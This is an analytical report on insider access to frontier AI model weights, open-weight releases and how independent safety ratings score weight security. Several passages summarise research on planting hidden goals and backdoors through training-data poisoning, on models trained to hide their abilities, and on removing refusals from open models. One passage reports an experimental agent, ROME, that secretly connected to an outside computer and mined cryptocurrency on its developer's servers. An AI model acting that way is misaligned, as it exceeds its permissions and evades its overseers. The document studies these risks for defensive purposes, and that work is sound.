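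However, people who have the weights may not have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, holding the weights alone would take 15 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Many companies can rent that much hardware, but few individuals can. Moonshot's staff presumably work with far more every day.

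The premise about copying is weaker, because an insider can also alter a model or misuse one that the public doesn't have. The conclusion also depends on a developer having only one model, when it may have many versions and publish only one.

### What stays inside after a release

The weights of every published model are secret for a while before release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to release the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These gaps are short, but they exclude the time between the end of training and the launch, which is unconfirmed for both models.

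People outside Moonshot may also have had early access. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI says it was working with "inference partners", meaning companies that run models for customers, to prepare for the release. Those partners may have needed the weights before then.

DeepSeek's staff were using V4-Pro before its preview release in April 2026. Qu reported in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that on launch day the company said V4-Pro was its internal "go-to agentic coding model" and cited feedback comparing it with two of Anthropic's models. This internal use was legitimate, but it gave some people enough time with the model to form an opinion of it before outsiders had access.

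A developer can also publish one model and keep related models private. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialised models for subjects such as mathematics and code, then trained a single combined model to learn from all of them, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek published V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. It is unconfirmed whether it also published the specialised models, some of which could be better at their own subjects than the combined model.

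Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative case because Moonshot gave figures for what it held back. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the problems in a difficult hacking test, while the unrestricted version solved 90.5 percent. The released version therefore failed twice as many problems, which roughly measures the advantage of any staff who still have the unrestricted one.

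Once a model's weights are public, employees with access to its helpful-only version have little advantage over outsiders, who can train away the refusals and get something close to that version. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. But the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because no one controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Restoring knowledge that a model never learned is harder because it takes suitable data and more computing power, so an unrestricted version like Moonshot's is worth guarding even after the public version is out.

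Training data and users' conversations also usually stay inside the company, where an employee could still leak them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and some of its code but not its training datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

A plan to publish a model is a poor reason for loose controls during training, because the developer may not know early on whether it will be able to publish. In its template for safety frameworks, METR asks for security at RAND's SL3 before a company develops a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and says the company would not release the weights. Suppose a developer plans an open release, lets 500 people copy the files during training, and then finds in its final tests that the model has this ability. It can cancel the release, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy.

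### Tampering that every downloader inherits

A change that an insider makes to a model before release goes out with it. People's Daily Online cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That isn't a count of users, since one person can download a model many times, but it gives some idea of how far an altered file could spread.

Other companies also build on the published files. Thorbecke reports in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that the coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. If an insider had planted a hidden behaviour in either original, the new model would have started with it. Further training might remove the behaviour, but the new model's developer would have no particular reason to look for it.

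Correcting a tampered model is harder after an open release. A closed developer can replace the model on its servers, and every customer gets the corrected version. An open developer can publish a new file and a warning, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. However, outsiders can examine a published model in ways they can't examine a closed one.

Recent research suggests that this examination helps but is not reliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study both the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. People who download an open model usually have the weights but not the training data, and the experiment doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

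Later that year, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could give it a simple hidden behaviour. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The behaviour was harmless, and the largest model was much smaller than Kimi K3, so the result may not hold for frontier models. But it suggests that an insider who can add to the training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour without access to the weights.

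AISI also took part in a test in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them, but couldn't do so reliably. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for planted triggers in open-weight models. It is promising for people who download models, but Microsoft warned that it would not catch every kind of hidden behaviour.

Even when outsiders find odd behavior in a model, they may not be able to tell who or what caused it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time, and about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, a sensitive subject for the Chinese government. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be an accidental effect of training than deliberate, but only DeepSeek has the training records that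 could settle the question.

A fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can catch some tampering because it changes if anyone alters the file. Many developers publish fingerprints so that downloaders can check that they received the right weights. That check can't reveal a change made before the developer calculated the fingerprint. A developer could close part of this gap by recording a fingerprint when it finishes its final tests and having a second person compare it with the released file's fingerprint. Preventing tampering during training, like the tampering ByteDance alleges its former intern carried out, would still require controls on who can change data and code.

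Outside testers can also help before release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still due for release, so the two institutes had tested the model within Moonshot's 11-day gap. Their evaluation focused on how well the model could hack, and a search for planted behaviour would probably take longer. But it shows that a developer can leave time for outside tests before releasing weights, which it can't undo.

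### How far ahead an insider could be

The value of an unreleased model depends on what everyone else can already use. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It combined many tests into one score and compared the two groups on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11).

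Epoch also expressed the gap as a delay of four months. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations, each using a random resample of the test results. This threshold favors open models, and the delay grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

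Both estimates may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public tests, and that leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may make those models look worse than they are. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

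Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI (2026) found a gap of four to seven months for a model from June, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests.

### A timeline from January to June

Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and publishes its weights in May. In March it finishes a stronger model, B, and keeps the weights private. On Epoch's scale, A scores 5 points above the best model that anyone could download in January. B scores 8 points above that same January model, level with the best closed model that the public can pay to use. Suppose also that no other company releases anything better during these six months.

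| Month | What an insider has that the public lacks | Insider's lead over the best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| January | A, and the chance to alter it before release | 5 points |
| February | The same, plus a helpful-only version of A made for testing | 5 points |
| March | All of this, plus B | 8 points |
| April | The same; the last month to alter A before it goes out | 8 points |
| May | B, and the data behind both models | 3 points |
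| June | The same | 3 points |

Publishing A in May cuts the insider's lead from 8 points to 3. The lead would fall to zero only if the developer had no B or published it too. The argument for dropping controls is therefore strongest for a company that publishes everything it has and isn't training anything new, and few serious AI developers are in that position.

Moonshot's releases followed a similar timeline. It launched Kimi K3 in July and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October, after using much more computing power in the later stages of training. For part of those three months, its staff were presumably working with early versions of K3.1 Pro while the public had only K3.

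By Epoch's estimate, the insider in this example can't be more than about 8 points ahead of people who rely on downloaded models, because B is no better than the best closed model on sale. In March and April, the insider has roughly what those people will have four to six months later. The insider has no lead in general ability over someone who pays for the best closed model, but can use B without another company's refusals, account bans or records.

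For a company at the frontier, the same estimate is closer to a minimum. If B scored 12 points above the best downloadable model, its developer's staff would have a model 4 points ahead of anything the public could use, and Epoch's figure would not limit how large that lead could get. Meta's or xAI's unreleased models could be in this position, but outsiders can't tell until the companies publish results.

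An unreleased model that is ahead in general ability can also lag in an important skill such as hacking. An independent British test found that Kimi K3 was far behind frontier models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). An employee who wanted a hacking tool in early July would have gained less from K3 than its general scores suggested.

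But even a short lead can matter. Epoch reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An insider with such a model a month before release could have exploited that delay before most defenders knew a downloadable model could build such attacks.

### Which developers publish their strongest models

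The argument also applies to fewer companies than it did in 2025. The table covers models known to the public as of December 2026, so it can't show whether a company has a stronger model that it has never mentioned.

| Developer | Has it published the weights of its strongest known model? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Yes, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with some hacking ability removed |
| DeepSeek | Yes, V4.1-Flash |
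| Zhipu | It has published GLM-5.3 but kept GLM-5-Turbo closed |
| MiniMax | It published its main models earlier; December practice unconfirmed |
| Tencent | It publishes some models; unconfirmed for the strongest |
| Alibaba | No |
| ByteDance | No |
| Meta | No; the Wonder models are closed |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | No, on the latest information; their December practice is unconfirmed |

DeepSeek's entry looks odd because V4.1-Flash is smaller than V4-Pro. PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an article on a Korean developer forum, reports that DeepSeek began to retire V4-Pro in September and said V4.1-Flash had beaten it in tests, but published no supporting data. In October DeepSeek published the weights of an updated V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

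Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The security reason makes Meta's thin disclosure about insider access harder to excuse, because if the Wonder models are too sensitive to publish, outsiders have more reason to ask which employees can copy them.

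Money seems to be a bigger reason to keep models closed in China. When Alibaba and Zhipu launched closed models in spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explained that developers there have much less funding than their American rivals and need paying customers. Government policy could also discourage open releases. Transpacifica discusses a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met developers to discuss limits on their most advanced models, and suggests that companies might weaken a model before publishing it or withhold the strongest version. Either way, insiders would have access to a better model than the public.

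### Which of the eight questions still matter

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer matters whether copying them requires a second person. The number of people with access also matters less, at least for those who can only read the files. Both questions matter as much as ever for models the developer hasn't released. California's SB 53 covers these unreleased models, and the EU Code exempts one only if a downloadable model is more capable.

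When a developer releases a model's weights, it becomes more important to specify which assets its statements about insider access cover. The developer should say whether its rules apply to specialised teacher models, unrestricted versions, training data and models still in training, because "We publish our weights" covers only the released weights.

Developers that release weights should also disclose more about internal use, because their staff may still have an advantage there. They could state how long employees typically use a model before its release, and whether the company keeps a stronger version afterwards. Moonshot has partly done this by publishing both of K3.1 Pro's hacking scores, but who can use the unrestricted version is unconfirmed.

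The main concern with a closed model is who can take the weights out. When millions of people will download the weights anyway, questions about approval and logging should focus instead on who can change the weights, data or code before release, who has to approve each change, and whether the records would reveal a change that nobody approved.

Releasing weights makes outside checks easier in one way, because anyone can test the published file. But those tests can't show how the file was produced. For that, an auditor would need to see the training records and confirm that the model the developer tested is the one it published. Binding wording in a developer's commitments matters as much for open models as for closed ones. For example, an open developer could promise that "no model will be published until two people outside the training team have matched its fingerprint to the version we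 tested", and a former employee could show if the developer broke that promise.

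## What independent ratings can and cannot show

Testing a published model can't show who had access to it during training. Several organisations grade the developers instead, and a busy buyer or official might prefer a single grade to working through the eight questions for each company. The grades are a fair guide to how much a company publishes about safety in general, but they barely cover insider access and are a poor guide to it.

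### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, test results and a voluntary survey. Seven outside experts share the grading of each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

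The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, but only five of the eleven compared here: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Microsoft and Amazon were also missing from both 2025 editions. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026. That makes sense for comparing models, but it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, cloud companies whose staff may be able to access other developers' model weights.

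The index has no separate grade for security. The institute writes that it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. It instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company can therefore score well by testing whether its model can hack other people's systems, even if any of its engineers could copy the model.

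Access to models appears in one place, the indicator on treating risks. That indicator covers three kinds of safeguard, including "containment", which includes controlling who can reach a model. If a reviewer gave every area, indicator and kind of safeguard equal weight, which the method doesn't require, containment would make up a third of one of four indicators in one of six areas, or 1/72 of the overall grade. On the index's scale of 0 to 4.3, going from no marks to full marks on containment would then add about 0.06 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between xAI and Zhipu in July 2026.

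Meta's grades suggest that access also counts for little in practice. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C- a year later. In between, Meta removed its framework's only limits on who could access dangerous models. Reviewers credited the new version for describing threats better. That is a reasonable ground for a higher grade, but a reader could easily mistake the rise for a sign that Meta had tightened its controls.

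Grades can also rest on outdated documents. The 2026 edition includes evidence up to 3 June 2026, but its grading sheets cite xAI's framework of August 2025, which xAI replaced that December. The newer framework might not have changed xAI's D for safety frameworks, since reviewers mostly objected to weak thresholds and the lack of anyone with clear authority. But it did name controls on access to weights, which the August version did not.

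Two other indicators matter indirectly. One covers how companies monitor their models during internal use, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves. The other covers whether employees can safely report problems. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. If former staff fear such contracts, a false statement about access is less likely to come to light.

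### What companies told the survey

The survey answers, which the institute publishes in full, are more informative about insiders than the grades are. Three of the 35 questions concern internal use. Zhipu said it logs every prompt its staff send to its models and every answer, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. It also said it analyses all internal use for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs in real time. If these answers are accurate, Zhipu has better records of how its staff use its models than most of the American companies have described in public.

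Another option in the same question was more relevant to insider access. It limited helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. Zhipu did not select it. Zhipu may have no such models or may restrict them in another way, but its answer is no evidence that it limits access to them. Zhipu also confirmed that it had not yet published a safety framework.

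Meta told the institute that its framework was "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies, processes and safeguards were working. The institute asked companies which parts were unfinished, but Meta's published answer doesn't list them. The unfinished parts could include the heightened access controls for high-risk models that Meta promises in the framework.

The institute can't check any of these answers and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Still, an employee or a regulator could later compare the answers with the facts.

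### Ratings of frameworks and promises

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike the index, SaferAI sets the weights in advance. It also publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check individual scores. The criteria include security controls against model theft, but their share of the total score is unconfirmed.

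Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The difficulty of the test therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since some companies had already written much stronger commitments than most others had adopted.

SaferAI's study should cover Microsoft and Amazon, because both were on METR's list of twelve published frameworks, but their scores are unconfirmed.

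xAI's scores show how much this kind of rating depends on publication. In October 2024 SaferAI gave xAI zero out of five, the worst result of six companies, as Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported. By July 2025 xAI was at 18 percent. SaferAI had changed its scale, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the most likely reason for the improvement is that xAI had published a draft framework in February. Those same months included xAI's first leaked key and both unapproved changes to Grok's instructions.

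The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a tracker that grades companies on whether they have kept their Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign. The tracker's latest grades are unconfirmed. Such trackers are most reliable on simple facts such as deadlines. In May 2025, for example, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing its framework. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has "invested" in insider safeguards, because the commitment doesn't specify an amount or a result.

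Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, on topics from training data to energy use. Each question is worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, only one question appears to concern measures against the theft of weights, so a company could describe its controls on staff access in full and gain only one point. The index states that it measures transparency and not safety, which makes its scores harder to misread.

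### The only separate score for weight security

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most relevant study and one of the oldest. It scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. One promise was to protect unreleased weights, which the study divided into three yes-or-no indicators: whether the company had security practices for weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to the weights to relevant staff. A company passed an indicator only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

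The sixteen companies averaged 17 percent on weight security, compared with 54 percent across all the promises. Eleven scored zero on weight security, including Meta, although its overall score was at least 60 percent.

Microsoft and Amazon scored above zero, so each passed at least one of the three indicators. Their exact scores are unconfirmed. Sixteen companies with three indicators each could have earned 48 passes, and an average of 17 percent means that they earned eight. Five companies scored above zero, so if two of them had passed all three indicators, the total would have been at least nine. So at most one of the sixteen companies had published evidence of all three protections.

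These scores are out of date because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have since published more about weight security. Meta might pass an indicator today. The study doesn't cover xAI or the Chinese developers because they never made the White House commitments.

### The grades side by side

The table lists the weight security score separately from the overall grades. The December 2025 grades come from the index's next edition, which prints them for comparison.

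| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 (out of 100) | Weight security only, evidence to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 22% | 31 | 0% |
| xAI | D | D | F | 18% | 14 | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Unconfirmed | Not rated (62 in May 2024) | At least 33% |
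| Amazon | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Unconfirmed | 39 | At least 33% |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No framework to rate | 32 | Not rated |
| Alibaba | Not rated | D- | D- | No framework to rate | 26 | Not rated |
| Zhipu | F | D | D- | No framework to rate | Not rated | Not rated |

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge also gave Amazon 58 percent in an older, undated review. It praised Amazon's account of its data centres' physical security but took off points because Amazon had not committed to outside audits.

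The raters rank the companies differently. Stanford's index scored DeepSeek slightly above Meta and more than twice as high as xAI. The AI Safety Index put DeepSeek level with both companies that same month and below both in July 2026. One likely reason is that DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on how it builds its models, which earn points for transparency, but has no safety framework. Neither result is a reliable guide for a buyer who wants to know about staff access.

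The index grades of Chinese companies need careful interpretation. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't mistake legal differences for neglect. But it says the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect that regulatory environment and, to a lesser extent, each company's own choices. The index doesn't include Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent, and it is unconfirmed whether any other 2026 rating covers how they control staff access.

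### Two quiet companies with the same mark

A rater who works from public documents can't tell good controls from bad ones if the companies don't write about them. At one hypothetical developer, 20 people can read the weights, and the company pays outsiders to try to steal them using an employee's login. At a second, 900 people can read the weights and nobody tests anything. Neither company publishes anything about its controls. At a third, 900 people can also read the weights, but the company publishes a page about its security practices and insider-threat programme, and says that only relevant staff have access.

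Wang and colleagues' three indicators would give the first two companies 0 percent each and might well give the third 100 percent. On SaferAI's similar scale, 0 percent means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The companies' scores would accurately reflect what they published, but a reader who used them to decide which company was hardest to steal from would choose the third, which is no safer than the second.

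The Future of Life Institute says that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues point out that companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, but did not promise to publish how, so some may be keeping the promise without showing it.

An incident at Alibaba allows a rough test of the ratings. The institute found no public plan for monitoring Alibaba's models during internal use and gave the company an F in the area that includes such monitoring. Elsewhere, its reviewers mention an incident of "agentic behaviors without permission" and credit Alibaba with handling it properly. This is probably the incident that Alibaba-linked researchers described in a paper on ROME, an experimental AI agent. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine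 cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent.

So Alibaba had at least one control that worked, although the index had found no public plan for it, and the F was a poor guide to whether the company was monitoring its servers. The same alarm might have caught an employee who sent files out from those servers. But the case doesn't show that Alibaba guards its weights well, because the firewall caught the agent only after it had made the connection, and the case doesn't reveal how many people can copy a model.

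### The case for scoring silence

Companies have complained that ratings miss much of their work. Google DeepMind, for example, said after the July 2025 index that such reports didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. It is unconfirmed whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer has objected specifically to how raters score weight security. The most obvious objection is that describing defences against insiders could help an attacker, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may be why some companies say nothing.

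They reply that companies could probably publish more without harming their security, finances or reputation. The institute's survey supports this claim, since a ticked box about access to helpful-only models gives a thief almost no useful information.

Many companies don't answer the survey. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight took part for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine took part in 2026, including Meta and Zhipu. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't, although xAI had answered the previous survey. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer loses marks for that, as well as any marks its answers might have earned. This is a little circular, but a company can easily avoid the penalty by answering.

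Silence can also be evidence of weak controls, if companies with strong controls are more willing to describe them. Suppose that half of all developers have strong controls, and that 60 percent of those publish details, compared with 20 percent of developers with weak controls. Of 100 developers, 20 with strong controls and 40 with weak controls would publish nothing. A buyer who knew only that a company was silent should put the chance that it has strong controls at one in three, down from one in two. That difference justifies asking the company more questions, but not calling it unsafe. If careful companies publish less than careless ones, silence would instead be evidence of strong controls.

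Buyers and regulators can use a developer's silence without settling which of these is true. Stelling and colleagues suggest that regulators can use ratings to find gaps in companies' frameworks, and that businesses building on a model can use them to see what risks they might inherit. Ratings can show what to ask, but someone with more power than a rater has to get the answer. For example, a bank choosing between two models could ask both developers how many people can change the weights, and make the answer part of the contract. California's Attorney General could treat a missing description of insider controls as a possible breach of SB 53.

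### What an audit would add

An auditor with access to a company's systems could count the people who can read the weights, while a rater can only look for a published statement about them. The count should cover every account, because a sample can miss people who shouldn't have access. If 900 accounts can read the weights and 45 of them shouldn't be able to, an auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 27 percent chance of missing all 45. A computer can compare the full list of accounts with the list of approved staff, so there is little reason to rely on a sample.

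Audits also have weaknesses. A count is accurate only for the day the auditor makes it, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found this problem in outside tests of models, where some developers pay the testers and others don't disclose whether testers can publish their findings. They concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations. The index advises Meta to set up a way to audit its framework, and one reviewer noted that xAI's framework names no audit or oversight body.

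Internal audit, in which employees outside the responsible team check its work, is also rare in the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied. Seven scored 0 percent for it. Some of those companies may still have internal auditors, since large listed companies normally do, but their frameworks don't give those auditors a role in AI safety.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published an audit of insider access at any of the eleven developers. The closest published work is NCC Group's review of the design of Amazon's cloud servers, which didn't cover access to the weights of Amazon's own models. The SOC 2 audits that xAI and Microsoft mention might cover some relevant controls, but companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

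An auditor could confirm that the number of people with access is below a published limit, and could also publish the date of the audit, the systems it covered, and whether a tester with an employee's login took anything. With those four facts, a rater could give the company where 20 people have access a better mark than the company where 900 do, even if neither company published anything else.
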